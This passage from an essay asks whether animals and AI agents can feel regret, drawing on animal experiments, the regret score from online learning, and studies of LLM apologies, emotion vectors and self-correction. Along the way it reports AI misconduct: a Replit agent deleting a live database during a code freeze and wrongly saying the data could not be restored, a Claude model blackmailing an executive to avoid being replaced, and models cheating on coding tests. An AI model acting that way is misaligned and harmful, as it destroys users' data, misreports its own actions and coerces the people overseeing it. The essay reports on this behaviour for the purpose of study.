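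The example shows that recognising a better option isn't enough for regret. But behaviour may be evidence that an agent appraises its choice negatively, even if it can't establish that the agent has a painful experience. The rats' hurried eating is a hint that the missed offer mattered to them, though they might have hurried only to make up for lost time.

A later experiment offers better evidence that such mistakes matter to animals. The rats made them too rarely for anyone to tell whether they learned to avoid them in the long run. Sweis, Thomas and Redish (2018), in *Mice learn to avoid regret*, put 31 mice in a version of restaurant row that was their only source of food for 70 days. Each restaurant now had separate areas for hearing the offer and for waiting, so a mouse could accept an offer and then change its mind. When delays of up to 30 seconds became possible, the mice at first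 accepted nearly everything and often quit while waiting. Within about two weeks, they earned as much food as before, mainly by running more laps and quitting sooner. After that, they gradually began to deliberate before accepting, so that they had less reason to quit later. This didn't bring them food any faster.

A preference for faster food alone does not easily explain why the mice changed their behavior. Sweis and colleagues suggest that the mice were avoiding regret. But the mice might have been avoiding the effort of going in and coming out again, which would make a wasted wait unpleasant even if they never thought about a better choice.

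A different objection starts from Hoerl and McCormack's (2019) argument, in *Temporal updating, temporal reasoning, and the domain of time*, that animals can't think about the past as past. A dog that returns to dig up a bone needs only a picture of the world as it is now, with a bone in that spot. It updated this picture when it buried the bone, and it needn't remember doing so. Hoerl and McCormack don't apply this to the rats in the passages where they explain the theory, but it is easy to do so. A rat that looks back might represent the cherry restaurant as a good place now without thinking that it should have waited there. The two controls can't rule this out, because only a rat that had skipped a good offer would have such a picture of the place it had just left.

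A language model agent has an advantage over the rats in this respect. Its context can contain the deletion and the error message in the order they occurred, and the agent can draw inferences from that order.

Scientific American's *Humans Aren't the Only Ones Sorry They Ate That* points out that even with people, it can be hard to detect regret just by asking. With young children, the answer may depend on how the researcher asks. In *The Role of Controllability and Foreseeability in Children's Counterfactual Emotions*, 4- to 7-year-olds picked boxes, some with windows that showed the contents. When they had to say which choice they felt worse about, they tended to name the box without a window, whose contents they couldn't have foreseen. But another measure suggested that most of them may not have felt regret about either box.

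Children also provide evidence that learning from a bad choice doesn't require regret. *Do Children Who Experience Regret Make Better Decisions?* reports that children start switching away from a disappointing box at about the age when they start to feel regret, and that those who feel regret are more likely to switch. But when a researcher asked children who did not feel regret to recall what the boxes had contained, they switched too and could explain why. Regret may simply have prompted children to compare the boxes' contents, and a memory file could prompt an AI agent to make a similar comparison.

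### Regret as a score

Researchers in machine learning use "regret" for a number. It is the gap between what a learner earned and what the best fixed action would have earned. If u_t(a) is what action a would earn in round t, and a_t is the action the learner took, then after T rounds

Regret = max_a Σ_t u_t(a) − Σ_t u_t(a_t)

Suppose the coding agent must clear one table in each of four rounds, and afterwards learns what every option would have earned. Backing up the table always earns 6 points, because it is safe but slow. Deleting the table immediately earns 10 if nobody needs it and 0 if somebody does. Asking the owner earns an amount in between in the first and third rounds, but wastes time when nobody needs the table. The numbers are invented.

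| Round | Back up | Ask the owner | Delete at once | Agent's choice | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (table needed) | 6 | 5 | 0 | Delete at once | 0 |
| 2 (not needed) | 6 | 2 | 10 | Back up | 6 |
| 3 (table needed) | 6 | 5 | 0 | Back up | 6 |
| 4 (not needed) | 6 | 2 | 10 | Back up | 6 |
| Total | 24 | 14 | 20 | | 18 |

The best fixed action was to make a backup every time, which would have scored 24. The agent scored 18, so its regret is 24 − 18 = 6. If it had known which tables people needed, it could have scored 32 by switching between backups and deletions, and its regret would have been 24 − 32 = −8. Dynamic regret, a stricter measure, compares the agent with the best action in each round, and here it is 32 − 18 = 14.

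None of this requires the agent to compare anything. An observer can calculate the score from a log, and even a program that chose at random would have one. The score also doesn't depend on what the agent could have known. The deletion in round 1 counts equally against the agent whether the agent ignored a warning or had no way to look inside the table.

### Regret matching

Some algorithms do calculate regrets and act on them. In 2000, the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published a family of procedures known as regret matching. In its simplest form, the program keeps a running total for each action of how much more it would have earned by always taking that action:

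R_t(a) = Σ_{s≤t} [u_s(a) − u_s(a_s)]

It then chooses its next action at random, with probabilities proportional to the positive totals:

p_{t+1}(a) = max(R_t(a), 0) / Σ_b max(R_t(b), 0)

If no total is positive, the program may choose any action. In the example, the agent earned nothing in round 1, while making a backup would have earned 6 and asking the owner would have earned 5. The totals are 6, 5 and 0, so the program makes a backup next with probability 6/11, or about 55%. The same calculation applies to the other rounds.

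| After round | Total for backing up | Total for asking | Total for deleting | Probabilities for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 55%, 45%, 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 55%, 9%, 36% |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | −2 | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 4 | 6 | −4 | 2 | 75%, 0%, 25% |

After the program deletes a table without a backup, it is certain not to do so in the next round. To an observer, it appears to have learned from the mistake. Over many rounds, its average regret per round approaches zero, no matter how the payoffs change.

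Such a program clearly has two of the five parts of regret. It compares what it did with what it might have done, and the comparison changes its later choices. It recognises bad outcomes only in the sense that it registers low numbers. It has a record of "its" action, but the arithmetic would be the same if the experimenter had picked the action and entered it in the record. As for caring, the totals only determine what it does next. After round 4, it may again delete a table at once, because deleting would have scored well in two rounds, whereas an administrator who regretted losing her customers' records probably would not do so.

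This limits what we can infer from the behaviour of animals and AI agents. If an agent becomes more careful after finding out that another option would have been better, we have evidence of the comparison. But a few lines of arithmetic would produce the same behaviour, so we need further evidence for attribution and caring. Unlike the program, Camille and colleagues' patients cared about winning and losing, but their choices showed no clear sign of regret.

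### Do language models have regret in this sense?

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, measured this score in several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They describe regret as a measure of how "sorry" a decision-maker is in retrospect, but their experiments measure only the score. In each round, they showed the model the past losses of every action and asked for the probability that it would take each action next. They told it to use this history, but didn't say how or mention regret. The basic tests had two actions, with losses between 0 and 10 points that were random or followed a trend.

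The researchers tested whether regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average regret per round shrank. Roughly, if regret grows like t^β, where t is the number of rounds, the average shrinks when β is below 1. The average shrank in most of the tests, and GPT-4 sometimes had less regret than standard algorithms designed to minimise it. The models' explanations of their choices suggested that they added up or averaged past losses and chose partly at random, as successful algorithms do. In a longer test of 500 rounds with random losses, in which GPT-4o saw only the total loss of each action, β was 0.85, compared with 0.60 and 0.52 for two standard algorithms. Doubling the number of rounds would multiply GPT-4o's regret by about 1.8 and the better algorithm's by about 1.4.

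Park and colleagues also had models play repeated games against one another, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Regret usually grew slowly in these games too.

But they also found simple cases in which GPT-4 failed. In one, an adversary waited for GPT-4 to announce its probabilities, then imposed a loss of 10 on the action GPT-4 favoured and none on the other. A player that always gives its favourite a probability of 90% loses 9 points per round on average. Choosing the better of the two actions every round would lose at most 5 on average, because only one action carries a loss in any round. The player's regret therefore grows by at least 4 points per round on average. A player can protect itself by keeping its probabilities close to 50%. Over 20 repetitions, the researchers couldn't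 rule out that GPT-4's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. The same was true when the better action alternated but the losses were noisy.

The form of the record also mattered. In one test, the better action alternated for a while and then stayed the same. GPT-4 did better than any fixed action when it saw the full history, but much worse when it saw only the total loss for each action. Krishnamurthy and colleagues reported that summaries were key to success in a different task, where the payoffs of each action followed a fixed distribution. So whether a summary helps an agent learn depends on what it leaves out, and the same could be true of compaction for the coding agent.

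Park and colleagues also trained small transformers directly to minimise regret, and these succeeded in the cases where GPT-4 had failed. They stress that they didn't set out to show whether language models in general are low-regret learners, and newer models may well do better than the ones they tested. But even a perfect score would show only that a model chose well in light of past losses, not that it regretted any of them.

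### A gambling task for the coding agent

We could learn more about the coding agent from a variation on the two wheels. An experimenter could let it delete a table that turns out to matter, remove any apology from the transcript and give it another table to clear. In one version, the agent learns that a backup would have saved the data. In another, it learns that a backup would also have failed because of a rare disk fault. In a third, it learns that a backup would have saved the data, but also sees in the log that a user had ordered the deletion and ruled out a backup. In every version, the experimenter tells the agent beforehand that backups on this server are quick and nearly always work, and that the fault won't recur, so that it doesn't learn different things about backups from different versions.

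If the agent is more careful after the first version than after the second, the comparison with the forgone backup probably affects its choices. If it is also more careful after the first than after the third, it matters to the agent whether the choice was its own. Regret matching wouldn't produce this difference, because it would treat the user's choice like any other entry in the record. The agent might still have learned the pattern from stories about people who become careful after their own mistakes, so the experimenter should also use unfamiliar tasks unrelated to deleting data.

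To find out whether the agent cares about the difference, she could make the safer option use up something the agent otherwise tries to save, such as time before a deadline. If the agent gives up more of it for the safer option after a loss it could have prevented than after an equal loss it couldn't, even though the risk is the same, it is treating its own mistake as worth giving something up to avoid.

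## What apologies and internal signals of regret show

In the gambling task, the experimenter removes any apology from the transcript to isolate the effect of a preventable loss. But the apology may be evidence too. When a person apologises, we usually infer that she knows what she did, thinks it was wrong and means to do better. Whether we can infer any of this from a language model's apology depends on what causes the model to produce it.

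### Dinosaurs in Central Park

Janelle Shane, who writes the blog *AI Weirdness*, got ChatGPT to express deep regret for releasing dinosaurs in Central Park. Because this never happened, ChatGPT had no choice of its own to appraise and no better outcome to compare with the actual one. A model can therefore produce words of regret when it has no misdeed to remember.

It doesn't follow that all of a model's apologies are empty. An actor can apologise for a murder on stage and for forgetting the milk at home. Dinosaurs also look like an invitation to play along. It would be fairer to accuse a model, in the middle of ordinary work, of an error it hadn't made. How much an apology tells us then depends on how often the model apologises when it has done nothing wrong:

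Odds of a real error after an apology = odds before × P(apology | error) / P(apology | no error)

Suppose that users' complaints are justified half the time, and that a model apologises in 95% of the justified cases and 90% of the unjustified ones (invented figures). An apology then raises the probability that the model really made an error from 50% to only 51%. If the model apologised in just 10% of the unjustified cases, the probability would rise to about 90%. Even then, an apology would show only that the model can tell when it has made an error, which is a small part of regret.

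Training explains why models apologise so readily. In forums, emails and novels, people often respond to a complaint with an apology, so a model trained to continue such text is likely to apologise after a complaint. Reinforcement learning can strengthen the habit if raters prefer contrite answers to defensive ones without checking whether the model made an error. But raters could also mark a model down for apologising when it was right, so training doesn't have to produce indiscriminate apologies.

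### The argument that chatbots can't apologise

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue in *Chatbot apologies* that a chatbot can't really apologise. In one of their examples, a user tells Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer it gave the other day cost the user $130. Copilot writes that it is really sorry before asking what the question was about. In another, a chatbot running Meta's Llama model apologises for not providing links, then apologises again and gives two reasons. When the user objects that the reasons make no sense, it withdraws them and apologises a third time.

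The philosopher Nick Smith calls his ideal of an apology the categorical apology, and gives it twelve features. The person apologising gets the facts right, accepts blame that is hers to accept, names the principle she violated, commits herself to reform and redress, and feels appropriate emotions such as sorrow and guilt. A rote apology, such as a bank's recorded message about call delays, is at the other extreme. Smith uses the ideal as a benchmark, so an apology that falls short of it may still be genuine. Magnus and colleagues therefore need further arguments to show that chatbots can't apologise at all.

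Saying "I apologise" in the right circumstances is an act, like an umpire calling a player out, but doing it sincerely requires beliefs about oneself. If you hear someone say "I am angry", you learn that the speaker is angry, not that you are. Learning to write "I" from other people's sentences likewise doesn't give a model beliefs about itself.

Another argument is that apologies repair relationships between parties who recognise each other as moral agents, able to change their behaviour on purpose. Magnus and colleagues think a chatbot has no beliefs or intentions, and that even if it did, it couldn't make plans or build long-term relationships. Many chatbots retain nothing from a conversation after the user closes the window. They also tend to apologise because the user has complained, whether or not the complaint is justified. A person who did that might be smoothing things over, but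 we wouldn't call the apology sincere.

Magnus and colleagues argue that pretending a chatbot is apologising only directs our attention to an imaginary character. Other pretences are more useful. You can find a star by looking up from Orion's belt without believing that there is a hunter in the sky, and treating a chatbot's output as testimony may similarly direct us to facts we can check. Magnus and colleagues allow that an apology could also carry information if a system apologised more profusely for more serious errors and refused to apologise when it had made none, as the test of the false accusation requires.

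### Agents that remember and repair

Magnus and colleagues wrote about chatbots, but the coding agent that deleted the customer table can do more, because it can restore the table and save a note for later sessions. Its apology does moderately well on some of Smith's features.

| Feature of a categorical apology | The coding agent's apology |
|---|---|
| Gets the facts right | Yes, if its account agrees with the log |
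| Accepts blame that is the speaker's own | Disputed, since the company may be to blame |
| Names the principle behind the wrong | No, though the agent could easily add one |
| Commits the speaker to redress | It restored the table |
| Commits the speaker to reform | It made a backup next time, but the cause is uncertain |
| Comes with sorrow or guilt | Unknown |

Memory weakens the claim that such a system can't sustain a relationship. Magnus and colleagues anticipate part of this reply, arguing that if a chatbot happens to do better after apologising, the improvement doesn't indicate a change of heart or a decision that the apology expressed. This is plainly right when the engineer's rule caused the improvement. But when the agent has saved a promise in its memory file, we can test whether the promise affects its later behaviour.

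Suppose the agent writes, "I am sorry I deleted the customer table, and I will make a backup before every deletion." An experimenter prepares one version of the memory file that includes this sentence and another that records only the loss of the table. If the agent makes more backups with the first version, the promise is affecting its behaviour. A plain instruction to make backups might have the same effect, so she prepares a third version that attributes the promise to a different agent. If the agent keeps its own promise even when this slows its work, but ignores the other agent's when it is in a hurry, it is treating the words "I will" as binding on itself. This would be some evidence of the attitude towards oneself that Magnus and colleagues think chatbots lack.

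Memory wouldn't prove that the agent has beliefs, and if no language model has beliefs, memory won't make the agent's apologies sincere. But Magnus and colleagues acknowledge that other philosophers think the models behind advanced chatbots probably have states at least somewhat like beliefs. Their argument is convincing for a chatbot that forgets everything and apologises to anyone who complains. I don't think it rules out a real apology from an agent that has a memory, apologises only for its own errors and keeps its promises. That agent might still feel nothing, but Magnus and colleagues don't treat any single item on Smith's list as necessary for an apology.

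### The Replit database

A case from July 2025 closely resembles the example of the deleted table. The software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent made by Replit had deleted his live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. The agent admitted what it had done, called it a catastrophic failure and wrote that it had panicked. It also told him that the deletion couldn't be reversed, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data.

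The agent correctly reported the deletion but wrongly said the data could not be restored, and that mistake could have done the more lasting damage. If the agent's contrition had led Lemkin to trust everything else it wrote, he might have given up on his data. People may be less inclined to check claims that come with an apology, because someone who apologizes sounds as if they have stopped making excuses. The agent's readiness to blame itself was not evidence that it had checked whether the data could be restored.

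The agent's claim that it panicked is harder to assess. People who make a mistake under pressure often say they panicked, so a model could produce the same sentence without any corresponding internal state. Replit's chief executive also apologised, and the company began separating its agents' development databases from live ones. The chief executive had the authority to commit to that reform, and it worked through the software around the model, as the engineer's rule does.

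### Training a model to confess

Later in 2025, OpenAI published research on training models to make confessions. After its main answer, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. A grader rewards the report only for honesty, and nothing in the report affects the score of the main answer. If a single score covered both, a model that passed a test by cheating might lose reward by admitting it. With separate scores, the model keeps whatever reward its answer received and gets more for admitting that it cheated.

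A model's honest report on its own conduct can show that it has information about its misconduct that its main answer leaves out. Honest reporting is also more useful than apologising, because a model that had learned it well should deny things it didn't do, such as releasing dinosaurs. But a model can't report an error it hasn't recognised. The coding agent thought the customer table was unused, so just after deleting it, the agent would have honestly reported that all had gone well.

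A confession also doesn't show regret. The report is scored independently of the conduct it describes, so the training rewards the model for admitting violations but not for avoiding them. A model could delete a table every day and confess fully each time. To find evidence of regret, we would need to see whether the model later acted differently because of what it had confessed.

### "Regret neurons"

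A model's internal activations might settle whether it regrets something, if its words can't. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Compositional Architecture of Regret in Large Language Models*, looked for regret in three versions of Meta's LLaMA-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They started with 1,356 items from an existing dataset and put each question to the model in three stages. First, the model received false evidence and gave a wrong answer. Next, it received a hint that gently cast doubt on the evidence and was asked, "Do you regret your previous answer?" Finally, it received the true evidence and had to say which previous answer it regretted.

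The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier that detects a property from the model's activations. They used activations at the word "regret" in the second and third answers as examples of regret, and activations at equivalent positions in the first answers as examples of no regret. The probe correctly classified about 97% to nearly 100% of the items it hadn't seen in training, depending on the model.

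Cui and colleagues also divided up the "neurons" in the last layer, meaning the individual numbers in the list of activations that the layer produces. For each neuron, they calculated

R = average of r / (r + n)

where r is its activation in an example of regret and n its activation in an example without regret. They called neurons with high scores regret neurons, those with low scores non-regret neurons and those in between dual neurons. They then deactivated different groups by setting their values to −1 and ran the probe again. These are the results for the largest model, which has 8,192 neurons in the layer.

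| Neurons deactivated | Number | Probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 557 | 99.6% |
| Regret and non-regret | 860 | 99.6% |
| Non-regret and dual | 7,635 | 99.2% |
| Regret and dual | 7,889 | 49.3% |
| Chosen at random | 7,889 | 99.7% |

Cui and colleagues conclude that regret depends on groups of neurons working together, and that disrupting these groups reduces the detection of regret by up to 50.7%. That figure is 100% minus the probe's accuracy after the disruption (49.3% in the table). After the disruption, the probe classified every example as "no regret", so it was wrong about all the examples that contained regret, which made up 50.7% of the test set.

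More importantly, it measures the probe's performance, not the model's behaviour. The researchers say that their interventions affect the expression of regret and confirm that the neurons play a causal role. But they report no experiment in which the model rewrote its answer with those neurons deactivated and expressed less regret. Deactivating the neurons could stop the probe from detecting regret without changing how much the model expresses, just as covering most of a camera's lens could stop it from recognising smiles without stopping people from smiling.

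The grouping is also fragile. The score makes sense when both activations are positive, but activations can be negative. If r is 3 and n is −2.9, the fraction is 30. The combinations of neuron groups that affected accuracy also differed between models. Deactivating regret and non-regret neurons together reduced accuracy to 63.2% in the 13-billion-parameter version, but doing so had almost no effect in the 70-billion-parameter version.

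### What was the probe reading?

Every positive example came from the word "regret", so the probe could have succeeded by recognising the word. In the largest model, it failed at the first of 80 layers but was right 99.5% of the time at the sixth, even after the researchers had removed neurons at random. We would expect roughly this result from a detector of wording, because early layers tend to carry a good deal of information about the word itself. Cui and colleagues also describe no step that would exclude answers such as "I do not regret my previous answer", which contain the word too.

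They reply that the activation at "regret" reflects everything the model has read so far, including the false answer and the correction. Transformers do work that way, but the probe may not use all of that information. Even if it does use the earlier text, it could do just as well by detecting contrary evidence as by detecting regret, because the positive examples always follow a hint or the true evidence, while the negative ones follow only the false evidence.

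An experimenter could separate these possibilities by testing the trained probe on new cases. In one, the model reads the true evidence and writes "I got that wrong and should have checked", without the word "regret". In another, it writes about a character in a novel who regrets her marriage. In a third, it reads contrary evidence and rightly stands by its answer. A probe for regret should respond only to the first case. To test whether the probe's response depends on the model attributing the mistake to itself, the experimenter could also tell the model that a different system gave the wrong answer.

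The setting isn't ideal for regret, because the researchers gave the model convincing false evidence and it answered accordingly. A person in the same position might be annoyed at the deception but see nothing wrong with her choice. The researchers also define regret as occurring whenever a later answer acknowledges regret for the first one, so they studied expressed regret. They may have found real structure in how LLaMA-2 represents such expressions, but that doesn't show that there is any regret behind them.

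### Emotion concepts in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, took more care to separate an emotion from the word for it. The researchers, from Anthropic, studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, including "guilty", "regretful", "remorseful" and "sorry", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each. The instructions forbade it to use the emotion word or any direct synonym, so the stories had to convey guilt through trembling hands or unanswered calls. For each emotion e, they calculated

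Vector for e = average activation in stories about e − average activation across all the emotions

The researchers then removed patterns that also varied in emotionally neutral conversations. This left a direction in the model's activations, and they could measure how strongly any new text activated it.

These vectors respond to more than wording. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking some Tylenol, a painkiller. When the researchers raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams and left the rest unchanged, the vector for "terrified" became more active in the later layers.

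Sofroniew and colleagues also tested what the vectors cause by adding them to the model's activations while it runs, which is called steering. They first had the model choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to compute a chess-style rating for each activity. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons with another activity would now win about 77% of them with "blissful" steering and about 15% with "hostile" steering.

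The effects on conduct were larger. In one scenario, the model plays an assistant at a company that is about to replace it, and discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of runs without steering, in 72% when the researchers steered it towards "desperate", and in none when they steered it towards "calm". The researchers used an early version of the model for this scenario because the final version too often recognised that it was a test. In another experiment, the model had to write code to pass tests that no honest solution could pass. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% when the researchers steered against "desperate" to about 70% when they steered towards it.

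In one transcript from the coding experiment, the model wrote a function that checked ten entries of a list and assumed that the rest followed the same pattern. The "desperate" vector was turned up and changed what the model did, but its text showed no sign of desperation. ChatGPT, by contrast, expressed regret without having done anything to regret. So neither calm prose nor contrite prose shows whether a model has such a state.

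### Guilt and an angry user

The results for guilt are thinner but suggestive. When the researchers steered the model with the "guilty" vector and had it continue "He feels", it described a man who was ashamed and thought he was a horrible person. With the same steering, it continued "I feel" in the sample they print by describing itself as attentive and ready to help. Its representation of guilt seems to apply much more readily to other people than to the assistant.

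In another experiment, the researchers derived vectors from dialogues, one set for the speaker's emotions and another for the other party's. They then gave the model only the greeting "Hi, Claude." When they strengthened the vector for the speaker's own guilt, the model wrote a muddled confession about having disclosed information that it should have mentioned earlier. When they strengthened the vector for an angry conversation partner, it wrote that it understood the user was upset and apologised for the inconvenience, although the user was not upset and nothing inconvenient had happened.

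The researchers also compared the directions of the vectors, using a measure of similarity where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated. Among the vectors for the speaker's own emotions, the closest to "the other person is angry" were "sorry" (0.36), "guilty" (0.34), "docile" (0.33) and "regretful" (0.31). Together with the apology, this suggests that a model can apologise by representing someone else's anger, without representing any error of its own. That would explain why Copilot apologised for an answer that it couldn't identify. But the similarities are moderate, the apology is a single printed sample, and the same model wrote the dialogues. People also apologise to calm somebody down, and those people may still sincerely regret other things.

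Sofroniew and colleagues found that a vector for "anger deflection" became active when users complained about the model's work, even though the model usually stays calm in these cases. They think the vector represents the act of not expressing an emotion that the situation suggests, as when a character insists that he is fine, rather than anger that the model is hiding. They can't explain why such vectors respond to some very positive messages.

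### From a concept to a feeling

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions", meaning that the model behaves as a person with the emotion might, and that its representation of the emotion helps to cause the behaviour. They stress that this doesn't imply any subjective experience. The same vectors represent the emotions of the assistant, the user and characters in stories, and they track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The researchers looked for a signal that would follow one character's emotional state throughout a conversation and found no convincing one, although the model can retrieve the emotion from earlier text when needed.

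This matters for regret because regret is about one's own choice. A "regretful" vector that responds equally to a widow in a story and to the assistant's own deletion doesn't by itself link the regret to the assistant. When the researchers sorted the 171 emotions into ten groups, "regretful" shared a group with 31 others, including "lonely", "jealous" and "nostalgic". The vector may mostly represent a gloomy mood. To test whether it also represents a comparison between the chosen and rejected options, someone would have to vary what the model learns about the rejected one, as Camille and colleagues did for human participants with their second wheel.

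Another limitation is that steering shows what a representation can do when researchers turn it up, and the representation may do less in normal use. This is less of a concern for the blackmail study, because the "desperate" vector was also more active, without steering, on the versions of the scenario that led to more blackmail. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude because Anthropic doesn't publish its weights, and the researchers were studying their own employer's product. They do cite earlier work that found similar emotion directions in other models and used them to change what those models wrote. The existence of such directions is therefore well supported, but the effects on blackmail and cheating need testing in other models.

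Even so, the study gives us a way to test the Replit agent's claim that it panicked. "Panicked" is one of the 171 emotions, and in Claude's training tasks its vector became active when an interface stopped working or a user's account turned out not to exist. A researcher with access to the Replit agent's model could have checked whether a similar vector was active just before the deletion. If it was, and if turning it down prevented such deletions, the claim would be true in a functional sense. Even then, the model might have written "I panicked" only because people write that. Introspection experiments test whether models can report on their own internal states.

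### "I regret this; I should have made a backup"

The coding agent wrote these words after an error message, not an angry complaint, so it probably wasn't just pacifying a user. The second half of the sentence is more informative than the first. The agent could have written "I regret this" just as easily about an event it had no part in, but the second half describes something the agent could have done to prevent the loss, and anyone can check that against the log.

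An experimenter with access to the model could find out more by varying whether the agent or a different program deletes the table, and whether the owner reports the loss calmly or furiously. In each case, she would record whether the agent apologises, how active its "regretful" vector is and whether it makes a backup next time. If the apology and the vector depend mainly on the owner's fury, the agent is responding to anger. If they depend mainly on who deleted the table, something in the model distinguishes its own errors from another program's.

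She can then turn the vector down after the agent itself deletes something. If the agent still apologises but stops making backups, the internal state was guiding its conduct and the apology was a separate habit. If it keeps making backups, the record of the loss was probably enough to make it cautious, and neither the apology nor the internal state contributed much.

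## What self-correction shows about adaptive choice

An agent can improve its conduct without apologising, and how it does so may show more about its choices than words of regret would. The coding agent restored the customer table after an error message indicated that something had gone wrong and roughly what. Failed tests and users' objections can also alert an agent to its errors. Self-correction is intrinsic when nothing outside the system signals the error, as when an agent rereads its plan and notices that the table it is about to delete appears in an earlier list of tables in use.

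*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. An error message shows that an error occurred and often narrows down where, so a system that corrects itself well with outside signals may do badly without them.

A changed answer doesn't show that the system saw a reason to change it. The system may have tried again and been lucky, or given in to a displeased user. It may have reproduced the phrases people use when they reconsider. Or the software around the model may have forced the change, as the engineer's rule does.

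### Repairs and spoiled answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It then reviews its answers, corrects 12 of the 40 wrong ones, and changes 9 of the 60 right ones to wrong answers.

Repair rate = 12 / 40 = 30%

Spoil rate = 9 / 60 = 15%

Net gain = 12 − 9 = 3

Its accuracy rises from 60% to 63%. But very different models could reach the same 63%.

| Model | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Right in the end |
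|---|---|---|---|
| The model above | 12 of 40 | 9 of 60 | 63 |
| A cautious model | 3 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 63 |
| A restless model | 27 of 40 | 24 of 60 | 63 |

The cautious model misses most of its errors, but whenever it changes an answer, it is right to do so. The restless model changes about half of its answers, and its changes are nearly as likely to make an answer worse as better. Accuracy alone doesn't show which model can distinguish its errors from its correct answers.

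The two rates can also mislead unless we compare them with what chance would produce. Imagine a model that answers every question again without access to its first answers, with a 60% chance of success each time. On average, it will repair 24 of the 40 wrong answers (60%) and spoil 24 of the 60 right ones (40%). Its repair rate is higher than its spoil rate even though it can't detect which answers were wrong. We can see this by comparing the numbers of repairs and spoiled answers, which we should expect to be equal whenever a model just draws twice from the same distribution. In our example, there were 12 repairs and 9 spoiled answers. If each of those 21 changes had been equally likely to go either way, there would have been 12 or more repairs about a third of the time, so a net gain of 3 is very weak evidence that the model did better than chance.

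A low repair rate can mislead too. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* found that weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. The paper suggests that the errors a strong model still makes are deeper and harder to fix.

### From unaided correction to training

In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues reported that language models couldn't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Attempts at correction could even make things worse, according to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), which summarises this research. Other researchers found that models mainly had trouble locating errors. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that models could repair an error they couldn't find themselves when someone showed them where it was.

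Researchers then tried training models to correct themselves. In SCoRe, a method that Aviral Kumar and colleagues published in 2024, a model practises revising its own answers, and reinforcement learning makes successful revisions more likely. SCoRe shows that developers can train self-correction, but the model might learn to check its work or mainly learn to write as if it were checking. Researchers tried to distinguish these possibilities in experiments from 2025 and 2026.

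### The self-correction blind spot

A model may miss its own error because it doesn't know any better, or because it doesn't use what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these possibilities by putting the same error in two places. In one version, a user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3, and the model explains that it is 2. In the other, Tsui writes the wrong answer into the model's own reply and lets the model continue, and it ends its turn without correcting anything. He measured the difference by

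Blind spot = 1 − P(right in the end | error in the model's reply) / P(right in the end | error in the user's message)

A hypothetical model that recovered from 80% of the errors in users' messages and 28% of those in its own replies would have a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open-source models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4 had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

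The error was the same in both versions and Tsui set the temperature to zero, so neither ignorance nor luck can explain this gap. The models were also not yielding to pressure when they succeeded, because succeeding required them to contradict the user.

However, Tsui had planted the errors in the models' replies, so they weren't the models' own. He also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When he presented these as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Models may therefore miss most of their ordinary errors because they can't recognise them, whoever made them.

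Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. The typical example in the ordinary conversations that developers use to fine-tune models contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction, while the typical examples in two collections of text by reasoning models contain 30 and 170. When Tsui added "Wait" after the planted error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. Adding the word therefore produced some real self-correction, not just the appearance of reflection, much as saying "hold on" can make a person look again.

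Chen and colleagues asked a similar question about agents. They planted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in an agent's reasoning and told the agent to check its work. In some versions, they also put an exact copy of the step in a user's message, a tool's output or a block of saved memory. They tested nine models in 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 problems in each. In maths problems, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B never explicitly rejected the false step when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but did so in 86.7% of cases when it also appeared as saved memory. Two models trained to reason rejected it more often from the start, at 53% and 77%, and gained at most 30 percentage points when it was repeated.

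Repeating a claim just before asking a model to check it draws attention to the claim, whatever its label. Chen and colleagues tested for this in one model by marking off the repeated claim with brackets or neutral tags. They attribute part of the improvement to this separation and part to the label. They also counted only explicit rejections. The models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the false step, so the new labels did more to make the models point out errors than to improve their answers.

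This complicates the link between correction and regret. ChatGPT apologised for releasing dinosaurs, which it had never done, while these models corrected an error and never acknowledged it. An agent that attributes its conduct to itself should be able to say "I was wrong about that", and these models were worst at saying so when the claim appeared as their own. Still, neither experiment shows that a model recognises itself as an author. Tsui varied only a text's place in the conversation, and he limits his conclusions to the effect of that placement.

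### What happens after "Wait"

Reasoning models often write "Wait" unprompted, and in *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what follows. They collected 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models and used another model to mark every possible answer in them. They counted the text between one possible answer and the next as a reflection. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the total but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

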